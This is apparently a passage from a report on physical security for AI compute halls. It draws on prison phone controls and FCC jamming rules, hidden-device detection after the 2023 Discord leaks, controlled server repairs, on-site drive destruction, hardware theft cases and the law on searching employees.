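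South Carolina's prisons director, Joel Anderson, described the state's system as about 80 to 85 percent effective, according to Keith. He didn't specify whether he meant calls, phones or parts of the building. The difference matters because an inmate who fails to connect can try again. If the system missed one attempt in five at random, an inmate who tried five times would have about a 67 percent chance of getting through at least once.

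Under rules the FCC adopted in 2021, a designated prison official can send a phone's identifying details to the carrier, which must then disable it. Corrections1, a news site for prison staff, notes that carriers permanently disable both the phone and its SIM card, so the system needs to catch only some of a phone's transmissions. At the same 80 percent rate, a phone would have less than a 1 percent chance of making three attempts unidentified. But if the misses come from a part of the building the system doesn't cover, a phone there could work indefinitely.

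By September 2025, the FCC had processed more than 1,900 agreements to use carriers' frequencies, across 31 states, but had approved only 38 installed systems for shut-off requests. Cost has deterred many states. Oklahoma tried a cheaper approach in 2020, giving prisoners bracelets that detect phones, but ended the trial after gang members threatened participants.

### Jamming and the 2026 vote

A jammer transmits a radio signal that prevents phones from connecting to any network. Federal prisons can use jammers, but US law forbids anyone else to interfere deliberately with authorized radio communications. In September 2025 the FCC proposed to make jamming legal in state and local prisons by declaring that contraband phones there were no longer authorized.

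The FCC approved the plan on November 19, 2026. Neenan's *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (2026) reported that the order creates a new category of unauthorized signals that includes contraband phones. Other outlets also called the vote unanimous, but WVTF's *FCC votes to allow contraband cell phone jamming at state prisons* (2026) reported that Commissioner Anna Gomez supported only part of the measure and dissented.

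Prisons can choose whether to use jammers. Those that do must submit plans to the FCC before starting, run several tests to make sure phones outside still work, and notify officials if they move the equipment. Carr said the rule could take effect shortly after its official publication, and South Carolina hopes to be among the first to apply.

A court may reject the FCC's legal argument for allowing jammers in prisons. *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the FCC's reading of the law "tenuous". It also objected that a jammer affects every device in the area, including phones that the prison allows. An FCC commissioner warned in a statement on the proposal that jammers can block emergency calls and interfere with police and fire communications.

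Tests have given mixed results on whether a jammer's signal stays inside the prison. In 2008, a briefcase-sized jammer in a South Carolina prison shut down phones around an auditorium, while phones outside kept working. But TIA (2026), a telecommunications industry body, cited a later federal test in the state that found a risk of interference 20 and 40 meters from the jammer. The testers didn't measure how much farther the risk extended. Australia has used jammers in some prisons for years without disturbing outside users. New Zealand removed a system after it interfered with officers' safety alarms.

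Jamming is also expensive. WVTF cites an estimate by the Urban Institute, a think tank, of $1.5 million to $2.5 million per facility. At that price, equipping 30 state prisons in Virginia would cost $45 million to $75 million, not counting local jails.

The table compares these methods with the radio shielding that the SL5 draft requires.

| Method | Effect on a banned phone | Effect on an approved phone | What staff learn |
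|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Cuts off its calls, messages and data | Lets it connect | The phone's identity |
| Carrier shut-off | Disables it permanently | None | Nothing new, since staff must identify the phone first |
| Jamming | Prevents it from connecting while in range | The same | Nothing |
| Radio shielding | Prevents it from connecting while inside | The same | Nothing |

All four still let a phone in a compute hall take photographs and record sound, and its owner can carry the files out on the phone or a memory card. The Urban Institute gave this warning about prisons, where it is a secondary concern because most prisoners want to contact someone outside. It is the main concern in a compute hall because a thief who works there can leave with the files at the end of a shift.

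A private US operator can't legally jam phones, and FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency was not considering jamming outside prisons. Shielding blocks signals without transmitting, so it would be the better choice for a compute hall even if jamming were legal. A hall could also detect phones with receive-only equipment, which doesn't need the FCC's permission.

### From prisons to compute halls

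Contraband phones are common in prisons but may be less common in a hall. Many prisoners badly want a phone, to run a drug business or to speak to their children. Emily Barnes, who founded a prisoner advocacy group in Oklahoma, told KGOU that some people use contraband phones because they can't afford $300 or $400 a month for official calls. This demand lets smugglers earn money repeatedly. Hall workers have passed background checks and get their own phones back every evening, so far fewer of them should have any reason to smuggle one in.

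A phone would be harder to find in a compute hall than in a prison. A prisoner who wants to use a phone for months has to hide it, charge it and often share it, and each of these can lead staff to it. Staff in England and Wales found chargers in 8,418 incidents in the latest year. If officers searched a cell once a month and had a 10 percent chance of finding the phone each time, they would have about a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year. A worker who brings a phone into a hall for one shift may be searched only once, at the door. An operator therefore can't assume that it would find as large a share of phones as prisons eventually do.

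Contraband has fewer routes into a compute hall than into a prison. No one lives in the hall to collect packages, so drones and thrown objects matter much less, and nearly everything arrives with a worker, a visitor or a delivery. Searches at the door are therefore more worthwhile than in a prison, provided that guards also check deliveries.

The prison evidence on staff is the most relevant to a compute hall. Closing other smuggling routes made corrupt officers more valuable, and the same could happen with technicians as AI developers close ports and limit network transfers. A foreign intelligence service that can no longer copy weights remotely has more reason to pay or threaten a technician. Some prison staff thought that consistent searches protected them from such pressure, since prisoners had less reason to approach an officer who couldn't get anything through the gate. This is a good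 argument for searching everyone who enters a hall, including managers and guards.

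## Searching for hidden devices after the 2023 Discord leaks

Some phones will get past any search at the door, so secure sites also look for devices inside their rooms. In June 2023, after Jack Teixeira posted classified documents on Discord, the Pentagon told its offices to prepare for such searches. Sensors that pick up a phone's radio signals should suit a compute hall fairly well, but they can't find a camera or memory card that isn't transmitting. Detectors that can find non-transmitting electronics are of little use near racks full of servers.

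### The memo and its deadline

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day security review after Teixeira's arrest and issued a memo about the results on June 30, 2023. PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak* reported that the memo called for "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures" inside SCIFs and special access program facilities.

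An office could have met the September 30, 2024 deadline by budgeting for detection systems without installing any. *Implications of the SECDEF Memo of June 30, 2023* quotes the memo as telling offices to "program for" the systems, which in Pentagon budgeting means to plan and set aside money. In the same article, Brett Walkenhorst, chief technology officer of Bastille, which sells such systems, wrote that they would need to be "in place" by that date.

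### What offices had bought by 2026

There seems to be no public count of rooms with sensors. Purchase notices give a rough idea of progress and show that some offices were still at an early stage more than 18 months after the deadline.

In January 2025 the Space Development Agency, which builds military satellite networks, bought detectors for a site in North Dakota. The detectors respond to cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, according to SAM Daily's *WallHound Detectors* (2025). Hill Air Force Base in Utah planned a similar purchase in June 2026, citing the Pentagon's mandate, according to Cleat's *Wireless Intrusion Detection System*. That month US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, was seeking 112 fixed sensors. Cleat's *PRISM Wireless Intrusion Detection System (WIDS)/ IPMS* lists costs for two buildings.

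The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, was still researching the market for wireless detection systems in June 2026. But HigherGov's *Wireless Intrusion Detection Systems (WIDS) RFI* links this research to an earlier $2.7 million contract for access controls, cameras and wireless sensors. That contract began in June 2022, so some sites were probably installing sensors before the memo.

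The December 2025 checklist in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025) includes an item for inspectors to make sure nobody is using unauthorized wireless devices near classified systems, but the item doesn't require any detection equipment.

### How the methods compare

The ranges in the table are rough, and those for radio and magnetic detectors vary widely with the equipment and the building.

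| Method | What it senses | Typical range | Common false alarms | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radio sensors | Cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals | Tens of meters indoors | Phones just outside the room, approved medical devices | Anything that isn't transmitting |
| Handheld radio detector | The same signals | Similar, but the user can walk toward the source | The same | Anything silent during the walk |
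| Semiconductor-junction detector | Electronics, whether on or off | 15 to 30 cm | Rust, touching metals, legitimate electronics | Which electronics don't belong |
| Magnetic detector | Magnets, iron and many steels | Less than about a meter for a phone | Tools, carts, moving doors | Objects with very little magnetic material |
| Physical inspection | Anything that looks out of place | Arm's length | Unfamiliar but legitimate parts | Devices inside equipment that nobody opens |

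### Radio sensors

A fixed radio sensor is a receiver on a wall or ceiling that transmits nothing. Software estimates where a device is by comparing the strength or exact arrival time of its signal at several sensors. DISA wants a system that shows the device's position on a floor plan, recognizes approved devices and keeps at least 90 days of records.

DISA also asks for the system to work at least 95 percent of the time, not counting maintenance. That would allow up to 438 hours of faults a year, or about 18 days. A compute hall that relied on sensors would need extra patrols whenever they failed.

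In *New security standards for electronic device detection* (Military Embedded Systems, 2024), Walkenhorst claims "zero false alarms" for systems that decode the messages a device sends, arguing that only a real wireless device could have sent a message the system can decode. But the device might be a phone in the corridor or an approved hearing aid. If the estimated position is wrong by three meters, a phone on the far side of a wall can appear to be inside the room, and guards will search for it there.

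Official rules on wireless monitoring may also cover less than a buyer expects. The Department of Defense's *Commercial Wireless Local-Area Network Devices, Systems, and Technologies* (2025) requires a wireless intrusion detection system (WIDS) wherever the department runs its own Wi-Fi. The WIDS must work around the clock and locate unauthorized Wi-Fi devices, but it doesn't have to monitor Bluetooth or cellular signals. An AI developer that asked only for a "WIDS" could get one that misses a phone using only the cellular network. The order should list the kinds of device the system must find.

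The same instruction lets officials replace continuous monitoring of unclassified Wi-Fi with occasional walk-throughs using a handheld scanner, if continuous monitoring is infeasible or unwarranted. Handheld detectors are also useful for finding the exact source of a signal. Govly lists a Navy order for seven of them for the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. But walk-throughs will usually miss a phone that is inside only briefly.

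Radio sensors work best for catching employees who forget to leave their phones outside, because those phones are usually still on and transmitting. They can also reveal a phone that an outsider has taken over, if it sends its recordings from inside the room. They cannot detect an insider's device that records without transmitting.

Operators can also use sensors to measure how well the door search works. If guards find 40 phones in a month and sensors find ten more inside, the guards caught at most 80 percent of the phones people brought. If the sensors detect only half of the phones inside, the guards caught about 67 percent. Few other methods would let an operator estimate this rate every month without planting test devices.

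### A hidden network on a warship

A case on the warship USS Manchester shows why somebody has to check signals against a list of real equipment. In 2023, 17 chiefs, or senior enlisted sailors, bought a Starlink satellite dish to get private internet access at sea, according to KPBS (2024). Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) reported that they mounted the dish on the outside of the ship.

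After other sailors noticed the Wi-Fi network, Grisel Marrero, the chief who led the scheme, renamed it to look like a wireless printer, though the ship had no general-use wireless printers. The New American's *Senior Enlisted Leader Risked Navy Warship in South China Sea* quotes Navy Times as reporting that two people searched inside the ship and found nothing. They didn't check the exterior. The dish was discovered four months into the deployment.

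The ship carried only 80 to 120 sailors, and the network was transmitting the whole time. A sensor would probably have detected it, but someone would still have had to ask which printer the signal came from. Staff in a compute hall should therefore match each approved signal to a particular machine they have seen, rather than rely on the broadcast name.

### Detectors for switched-off electronics

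A semiconductor-junction detector, also called a non-linear junction detector, can find a device that has no power. It sends out a radio signal at one frequency and picks up signals that return at two and three times that frequency, the second and third harmonics. Diodes and transistors produce these harmonics because the current through them isn't proportional to the voltage.

For a weak signal, the current through a junction is roughly aV + bV² + cV³, where V is the voltage and a, b and c depend on the material. If V is a wave of frequency f, squaring it produces a wave at 2f, and cubing it produces one at 3f. A semiconductor junction conducts better in one direction than the other, so its squared term is large. A contact between two metals tends to distort both halves of the wave about equally, so its distortion comes mainly from the cubed term.

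According to Crypto Museum, a modern non-linear junction detector can distinguish a circuit from a rusty nail with reasonable certainty by comparing the second and third harmonics it receives. The patent *Non-linear junction detector* describes semiconductors as returning mainly the second harmonic, and junctions between dissimilar metals as usually returning mainly the third. Charles Bovill invented the detector during the Second World War to find corrosion under aircraft paint.

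Mobility Engineering's *Remote Detection of Electronic Devices* (2018) put the maximum range at about two meters and the usual range at 15 to 30 cm. In a simple model, doubling the distance makes the device's reply 64 times weaker. The power reaching the device falls with the square of the distance, and the second harmonic it sends back grows with the square of that power, so the harmonic falls with the fourth power of the distance. It weakens by the square of the distance again on the way back, so the reply falls with the sixth power overall.

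Such a short range makes sweeps slow. A hall 30 meters long, 20 meters wide and four meters high has 400 square meters of wall. If the operator covers a strip 20 cm wide and moves the detector at 10 cm per second, sweeping the walls alone takes about five and a half hours.

The method largely fails beside the racks because every server is full of semiconductors and the detector responds to all of them. It is most useful before the machines arrive, when the room should contain almost no electronics. Afterwards, staff could still use it on chairs, carts and sections of wall well away from equipment.

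Another approach uses the faint emissions that running electronics give off even when they aren't transmitting. *SpyDir* (2026) presents a system that uses these emissions to locate hidden devices without a handheld scanner, whereas most earlier systems of this kind could only report that a device was present. The method could eventually find a silent camera in a meeting room if the camera was on. In a hall, the servers' own emissions would make the search much harder, and an unpowered memory card emits nothing to detect.

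### Magnets and searches by eye

A magnetic detector measures small changes in the surrounding magnetic field. Phones disturb the field even when switched off because their speakers contain magnets. Steel racks produce a steady effect that the detector can ignore, but a technician pushing a cart or opening a rack door would set it off. The detector is therefore better suited to a quiet entrance than to the aisles of a hall. It also responds only weakly to memory cards.

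Physical inspection doesn't depend on signals or magnets, but it takes a lot of work. If an inspector spends two minutes on the outside of each server, a hall of 5,000 takes 167 hours. Inspecting every machine weekly, as RAND suggests for its level 5, would keep more than four people busy full time. Photographs of each rack taken when it was installed would help inspectors notice additions, and software could do some of the comparing.

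Inspecting the outside of a machine won't reveal a device hidden inside it. From 1976, Soviet intelligence hid eavesdropping equipment in 16 IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The operation lasted eight years, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *GUNMAN Project found typewriter implants in U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (2024). An NSA history describes how the project that uncovered the bugs also replaced the embassy's equipment.

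Few operators could replace a whole hall's equipment for inspection, but an operator could remove some servers at random and compare their insides with a trusted model. Suppose 16 of a hall's 5,000 servers contained an implant. Opening 100 would give about a 28 percent chance of including at least one of the 16, and opening 500 would raise it to 82 percent. The inspectors would also have to recognize the implant. If only one server had been altered, opening 500 would give a 10 percent chance of picking it, so it is better to protect machines during delivery and repair than to rely on finding an implant later.

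### Radio sensors among racks and shielding

Suspicious radio signals are easier to identify in a compute hall than in an office. The servers communicate by cable, so the operator can ban wireless equipment from the hall and treat nearly every signal from inside as suspicious. Technicians' tablets can connect by cable too. The exceptions would be mainly medical devices, which security staff have already reviewed and can put on the approved list.

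Electrical noise from the servers can hide weak signals. Systems that decode messages handle this better than those that only measure signal strength, because noise rarely looks like a valid message. The metal racks are a bigger problem because they block and reflect radio waves. A signal may reach one sensor directly and another only after bouncing off several racks, which makes the device's estimated position less accurate. The operator may need sensors in every aisle and should calibrate them after the racks are installed.

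Radio shielding makes the search easier by keeping out signals from phones in the corridor or parking lot, so a signal that the sensors detect almost certainly comes from inside. The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN 169/23* (2023), issued four weeks after Austin's memo, called for shielding on the walls, floors, ceilings, windows and doors of all new SCIFs. The SL5 draft also requires shielding for Red Zones.

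But shielding can also make a phone transmit less. A phone normally transmits to a cellular network only after detecting one, and in a well-shielded room it may never do so. Its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth will often keep sending brief signals anyway, so sensors in a shielded hall have to cover those frequencies as well as cellular ones. The shield also reflects signals back into the room, which adds to the errors that the racks cause.

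### Vendor claims and tests

Public claims about these products' accuracy come mainly from the companies that sell them. Walkenhorst writes that lobby detectors are prone to false alarms, but Bastille competes with the companies that make them. He also writes that Bastille's is the only system of its kind with a particular government-recognized certification. Such certification is useful for checking that a product has the required functions, but it doesn't measure what share of phones the sensors find in a real building.

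Hill and Central Command each planned to buy from a single named supplier, so their purchase notices don't settle the question. Hill said it had identified only one product that met its needs, and Central Command wanted compatibility with its existing infrastructure. Neither notice reports a trial of competing products.

*Intermodulation Radar for P-N Junction Detection* compares junction detectors that send one frequency with those that send two, measuring both detection and false alarms. Using several frequencies may reduce false alarms from metal, a problem that Microwaves & RF's *Harmonic Radars Search for Hidden Devices* also describes. But in a compute hall, legitimate electronics are the hardest thing to rule out, and extra frequencies don't show whether a memory card belongs to the operator.

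An operator can test radio sensors before paying for them. Staff could carry an ordinary phone to 59 randomly chosen spots, including the spaces between running racks, and record whether the system detects it. If the system detects the phone at all 59, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that the true detection rate for that phone is at least 95 percent. Staff should also place phones just outside the walls to measure false alarms, and repeat the test whenever the racks move.

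## Repair work in server halls: tools, spare parts and drives

Servers in a large compute hall break down every day, and technicians have to bring in tools and spare parts to repair them. A repair gives a technician a legitimate reason to open a machine, connect a laptop to it and leave with a drive. The operator can't ban these objects, so it has to record each one and check that the records agree.

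### How many repairs a hall needs

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, reports that Meta's training of its Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. The run used 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. At the same rate per GPU, a hall with 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day.

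Newer data from Meta could put the number higher or lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, so reliability has improved. At the new rate, 100,000 GPUs would have 29 interruptions a day. But Salpekar and colleagues also report one failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day, and call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day.

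Many interruptions don't need a technician, because training can restart on the same machines. *Leto* (2026) reports that a restart was enough for 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. At 29 to 80 interruptions a day, that leaves between 8 and 62 that a restart wouldn't fix, some of which need only a reset.

IBM's experience suggests a number toward the lower end. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that the company's hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If the rate refers to servers, a hall with 12,500 of them would have 8 to 21 failures a day. The examples below assume 20 repairs a day, though a hall could easily have half or twice as many.

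Few of these repairs are urgent, since a large operator can keep spare GPUs ready and move the training job onto them. If each repair takes three days, 60 servers are out of use at any time. They hold 480 GPUs, about 0.5 percent of the total. At $30,000 each, those idle chips would be worth about $14 million. An operator would want to avoid delays that long, but it can accept an extra hour for a proper check.

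### One repair from fault to exit

Suppose a server fails, and tests point to its main circuit board and one of its drives. The replacements arrive by truck, and a technician from the manufacturer brings a laptop, two cables and a set of tools. The table shows how an operator could control the visit.

| Step | Control | Record it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The server fails | Software removes it from the training job and cuts it off from the network | Repair ticket with the server's serial number and the suspected parts |
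| Replacement parts arrive | Staff inspect them and match them to the ticket | Delivery scan with each part's serial number |
| The technician arrives | Guards check an approved list, and an escort takes over | Visit log with the technician, escort and ticket |
| The laptop and tools go in | Staff confirm that a manager approved the laptop, then inspect and count everything | Tool list signed by the technician and escort |
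| Before anyone opens the server | Staff disconnect its working drives and lock them up | Serial numbers and location of the drives |
| The technician makes the repair | The escort watches the work | Start and finish times, and any alarms |
| The server returns to service | Staff check its ports, settings and parts | Test results and new serial numbers |
| The failed parts leave the rack | Two employees take them to a locked store | Custody log with both names |
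| The technician leaves | Staff count the tools again, and guards search the technician | Second signature on the tool list |

The records overlap, so they can be checked against each other. If the ticket lists one failed drive and the custody log shows two, someone has to explain the second drive. Software can make these comparisons, but a person outside the repair team should follow up any mismatch.

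Several of the steps come from NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the current maintenance rules in *Maintenance (MA)*. The operator must approve and monitor all maintenance, keep a list of authorized maintenance staff, and check afterward that its security controls still work. The catalogue leaves some important details to the operator, including who may approve the removal of equipment and what information staff must erase from it first. For an AI developer, the information to erase should include model weights, keys, fault logs and saved copies of memory.

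At the loading dock, Microsoft scans each arriving component into its inventory and inspects unscheduled deliveries before they can enter a computer room. Google keeps its docks separate from the rest of the building and requires a guard for every shipment, according to Wong. Spare parts need these checks because someone could alter one before it arrives. Where the hardware supports it, Google also uses attestation, in which a device proves its identity cryptographically before it can join the system. Attestation can expose a counterfeit but may not reveal that someone has added something to a genuine part.

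The NIST catalogue calls for technicians without the necessary clearance to have an escort who is cleared and technically qualified. A guard without technical training can see someone pocket a drive but probably can't tell whether a typed command tests the memory or copies a file. Escorting takes a lot of qualified staff time. If each visit lasts 90 minutes, 20 repairs a day take 30 hours of escort time, or nearly four full shifts.

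The catalogue also requires staff to clear the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage before an uncleared technician starts work. This probably protects data better than the escort does, since the technician can't copy a drive locked in a cabinet. But for Class C services FedRAMP requires only the escort, so an operator approved at that level may not have adopted the storage rule.

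A server that won't start can't run software to wipe its data. Cutting the power normally clears ordinary memory and GPU memory soon afterward, but not the drives, which staff can then pull out by hand.

NIST's catalogue also includes an option to limit repairs to trusted facilities, which FedRAMP doesn't require at any level. A compute hall could use a repair room outside the secure area. Employees would remove the drives and wheel the server out, so the vendor's technician would never enter the hall. However, an eight-GPU server can weigh more than 100 kg, and some faults appear only when the machine is connected to the rest of its rack.

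### Counting tools as aircraft mechanics do

Aircraft mechanics count their tools before and after each job because a wrench left in an engine can cause a crash. They keep the tools on a shadow board, a panel or foam tray with an outline for each one, so a missing tool is obvious. If one is missing, they stop and search, and the aircraft doesn't fly until they find the tool or an authorized person is satisfied that it isn't on board.

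The number of accidents this prevents is hard to measure, because the public rarely hears about tools that mechanics find before takeoff. The failures show how much the checks depend on staff stopping work when a tool is missing. In December 2023, engineers in Los Angeles left a 1.25-meter nylon tool in an engine of a Qantas A380. Australian safety investigators found that staff hadn't started the lost-tool procedure before releasing the aircraft. It flew for almost 300 hours before anyone found the tool.

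If a screwdriver or USB stick goes missing during a repair, the server should stay off the network until staff find the item. A screwdriver may be inside the server, where it could cause a short circuit. A USB stick may still be plugged into a machine, or someone may be carrying it out of the building. Keeping the server offline adds little disruption because it was already out of service.

The counting doesn't take long either. At two minutes per count and two counts per repair, counting for 20 repairs a day would take 80 minutes. Microsoft already counts temporary access badges at the start and end of each shift and audits its physical keys daily, so the routine wouldn't be strange to datacenter staff.

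Counting still can't reveal copied data or a USB stick swapped for an identical one. Serial numbers help against swaps, but the best protection against copying is to never let tools with memory leave.

### Site-owned tools and vendor laptops

Sandia National Laboratories bars visitors from bringing their own computers and storage into its Limited Areas without a one-time exception. It exempts test, measurement and diagnostic equipment, such as volt meters and oscilloscopes, from the registration it requires for other controlled articles. A basic volt meter stores nothing that matters, but many modern oscilloscopes have USB ports and can save files. A compute hall would do better to exempt only instruments that have no storage and can't connect to a computer.

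If the operator admits a vendor's laptop, the NIST catalogue calls for staff to inspect it for unauthorized changes and check any diagnostic media for malicious code. These inspections can find known malicious software, but they can't rule out a hidden copy of a file on the laptop when it leaves. The vendor may also have connected the laptop to other customers' machines that week.

Using site-owned laptops for repairs avoids most of the work of checking vendors' laptops. The vendor supplies its diagnostic software, staff check and install it, and the laptop stays in the hall. Fifteen laptops at $2,000 each would cost $30,000. At 20 repairs a day, checking a vendor's laptop for 15 minutes on the way in and again on the way out would take ten hours of staff time a day, or about $180,000 a year at $50 an hour.

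Vendors may object that their software is confidential or changes too often. The operator can address this in the purchase contract, since it has the most bargaining power before it buys. If the site can't reasonably own a rare instrument, staff could remove the instrument's storage before it leaves, or keep the storage and pay for a replacement.

The vendor's engineers often want diagnostic files to work out why a part failed. A short text log is usually harmless, but a saved copy of a server's memory could contain model weights or a key. The company's employees should therefore review the files and send them over its own monitored connection, with a size limit. That way, the technician doesn't need to take them away on a laptop.

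### Metal detectors at the exit

Google and Microsoft both have metal detectors at the exits from their datacenter floors. Google Cloud also runs its own detectors in buildings that belong to other companies, which matters for AI developers because many of them rent space. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires people to use their badges both to enter and to leave server rooms. Fortune (2015) described metal detectors among the barriers around AWS server rooms but did not say whether people passed through them on the way out. None of these companies reports results, such as how many drives the detectors have stopped.

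In November 2022, four solid-state drives (SSDs) were stolen from the German software company SAP's data center in Walldorf. An SAP employee later bought one on eBay and found that it contained personal records of more than 100 colleagues. Data Center Dynamics reported that people leaving the data center faced no physical checks, although SAP considered it a secure location. It was reportedly the fifth time in two years that drives had gone missing from the company's European data centers.

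An exit search might not have stopped the theft, because the drives had first gone to an unsecured building in the same complex, and the thief took them from there. A guard would have let the drives through if someone had permission to move them. SAP therefore needed a secure place to keep drives after they left the data center. Encryption would also have helped if SAP had kept the key elsewhere, but the data on the recovered drive was evidently readable.

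### Destroying drives on site

Google technicians pass old drives into the destruction room through a two-way locker, according to ServeTheHome, so they don't have to go in themselves. Google staff overwrite each drive with zeros and check that nothing remains. If they can't erase a drive, they store it securely until it can be destroyed. Data Center Knowledge reported that robots now destroy the drives instead of employees, which leaves fewer people with a chance to take one.

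A Microsoft employee wrote on the company's support forum in 2021 that it destroys failed and retired drives on site at every datacenter (*How does Azure delete the data*). Microsoft's current documentation is less specific. According to it, the company requires on-site destruction for some equipment, depending on its classification, and hires an outside firm for some destruction work. Microsoft ships equipment with locks and tamper-proof seals, and the recipient counts the contents on arrival. AWS keeps storage that held customer data under its control until staff have securely decommissioned it, which could happen on site or elsewhere.

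Failed drives are harder to erase than working ones. Salpekar and colleagues describe a software fault that locked SSDs in a read-only state, in which a computer may be able to read the data but can't overwrite it. Even on a working SSD, ordinary overwriting can miss spare areas of memory. An operator that encrypts every drive can destroy the key instead, but it still needs to shred any drive whose encryption it can't confirm.

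Microsoft shredded two million hard disks in 2022, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is using AI-powered robots to help dismantle and destroy hard drives*. At that volume, losing one drive in 10,000 would mean 200 missing drives a year.

Disposing of failed drives is much easier for a single compute hall. Meta's breakdown of the 32,000-GPU job lists 678 interruptions. Of these, 406 involved a physical component such as memory, a GPU, a cable or a drive, including 30 that involved SSDs. If the same share applied to a hall with 20 repairs a day, it would have about 540 failed drives a year, or ten a week. Two employees could check ten serial numbers and watch the drives go through a shredder in less than an hour.

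### Contractors and staff who stole hardware

Watching the destruction matters because a certificate of destruction may be false. Nikhil Parekh drove for a company that government agencies and businesses in the Washington area paid to destroy old computers and phones. From 2022 to 2023, he and others took equipment and sold it to electronics resellers, then had the company send clients certificates of destruction, according to *Guilty Plea in Theft and Sale of Hundreds of Government-Issued Phones*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. Some certificates claimed the devices had been wiped to NIST standards, Resource Recycling (2025) reported. One job he took devices from included 70 servers.

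Parekh, a former Wisetek driver, admitted taking hundreds of items, but court documents at his sentencing put the number in the thousands. Many are still missing, and most had received little or no data destruction (Staub, 2025, *Former Wisetek driver sentenced for ITAD theft*). Investigators traced some of the devices because they still had government asset tags. If he had removed the tags, the clients might never have found out about the theft.

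Parekh's motive was money, as it is for many people who steal hardware. But a thief who only wants to resell a drive can still pass its data to a stranger, as happened at SAP.

Thieves can also hide a theft by replacing the parts they take. In 2026 the FBI charged Terry Liu, a US border agency supervisor in Maine, with stealing parts from at least 46 government computers. Over 14 months, Liu allegedly replaced the parts with cheaper ones and traded in the originals for store credit. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* reported that 39 computers had different processors and eight had different hard drives. Liu's manager had ordered Liu in writing not to move any computers or parts, and hidden cameras later recorded the swaps during night shifts.

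A count of the computers would not have revealed the swaps, since all 46 were still there and presumably still worked. In a compute hall, software can read the serial numbers of the GPUs, memory and drives in each server every day. Any change without a repair ticket should trigger an investigation. The SL5 draft requires two people in the protected area, which would also have made the night-shift swaps harder.

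### Keeping failed parts or returning them

Manufacturers often want a failed part back before they replace it under warranty. According to Willgren (2014), data centers typically stored failed drives, destroyed them or returned them with the data intact. Willgren worked for a company that sells erasure equipment and had an interest in making this sound alarming, and practices may have changed since. Returning a failed drive is still a risk, though, because a laboratory may be able to read a drive that is too damaged for its owner to erase.

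Keeping every failed drive is affordable. At $1,500 each, replacing 540 drives a year without warranty credit would cost $810,000. Several server makers also sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements.

Keeping every failed GPU would be far more expensive than keeping every failed drive. Problems with GPUs and their memory made up 213 of the 406 component failures in Meta's breakdown. At 20 repairs a day, that share would mean about 3,800 GPU repairs a year. If each required a $30,000 replacement, giving up the warranty would cost about $115 million a year. GPU memory normally loses its contents without power, so an operator can usually return the GPUs and keep only the drives.

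Circuit boards need more care because they often have small chips that store settings, logs and sometimes passwords for the server's management controller. Staff should erase these chips before returning a board. If the board is too damaged for that, the operator can keep it. In either case, the operator should change the passwords.

Thieves can also steal returned parts in transit. They stole more than $100 million of data center equipment that way between June and October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which cites an NBC report. Some impersonated shipping companies, and others rammed escort cars. They probably prefer new servers to broken parts, but a shipment of failed GPUs could still look valuable from its paperwork. If the operator has kept the drives and erased the boards, such a theft costs it money but doesn't expose a model.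 Replacement parts that police recover from a hijacked truck shouldn't go into the hall, since nobody can be sure what happened to them while they were missing.

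## Apple's bag searches and the law on searching staff

In the United States, private employers can usually make searches a condition of the job, and the biggest lawsuits have been about whether they must pay staff for time spent waiting to be searched. In Germany, an employer often can't begin searches until the staff's elected representatives agree.

### How Apple searched its store employees

Many Apple store employees owned the same products they sold, so nobody could tell by looking whether an iPhone in a bag was stolen. Compute halls have the same problem. Whenever employees left the store, even for lunch, they had to clock out and then find a manager or guard, who checked every bag and compared the serial number of any personal Apple device with a record. Apple could dismiss anyone who refused.

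Employees sued in 2013. In their complaint, they said they usually waited 5 to 15 minutes, or about an hour a week, according to HR Dive. They later estimated 5 to 20 minutes, and up to 45 on the busiest days. The two sides disagreed about how many people the searches affected. Managers thought 30 percent of employees brought a bag to work, while employees said nearly all did.

A federal judge ruled for Apple because employees could avoid the search by leaving their bags and iPhones at home. The appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court what state law required.

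### Why the waiting counted as work

In *Frlekin v. Apple Inc* (2020), Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote for a unanimous court that Apple had to pay employees for time spent on bag searches. California employers owe wages for any time an employee is "subject to the control of an employer", even if the employee isn't working.

Judges deciding whether an employer controls a workplace activity consider where it happens, whether it is required in practice, how much the employer directs it, whom it mainly benefits and whether the employer enforces it with discipline. Apple kept employees on its premises for the searches, told them what to unzip and threatened to dismiss them if they refused, mainly to prevent theft.

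Apple argued that it could have banned bags and phones, so allowing them was a benefit to staff. Cantil-Sakauye called this far-fetched and quoted Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, as saying that people wouldn't think of leaving home without an iPhone.

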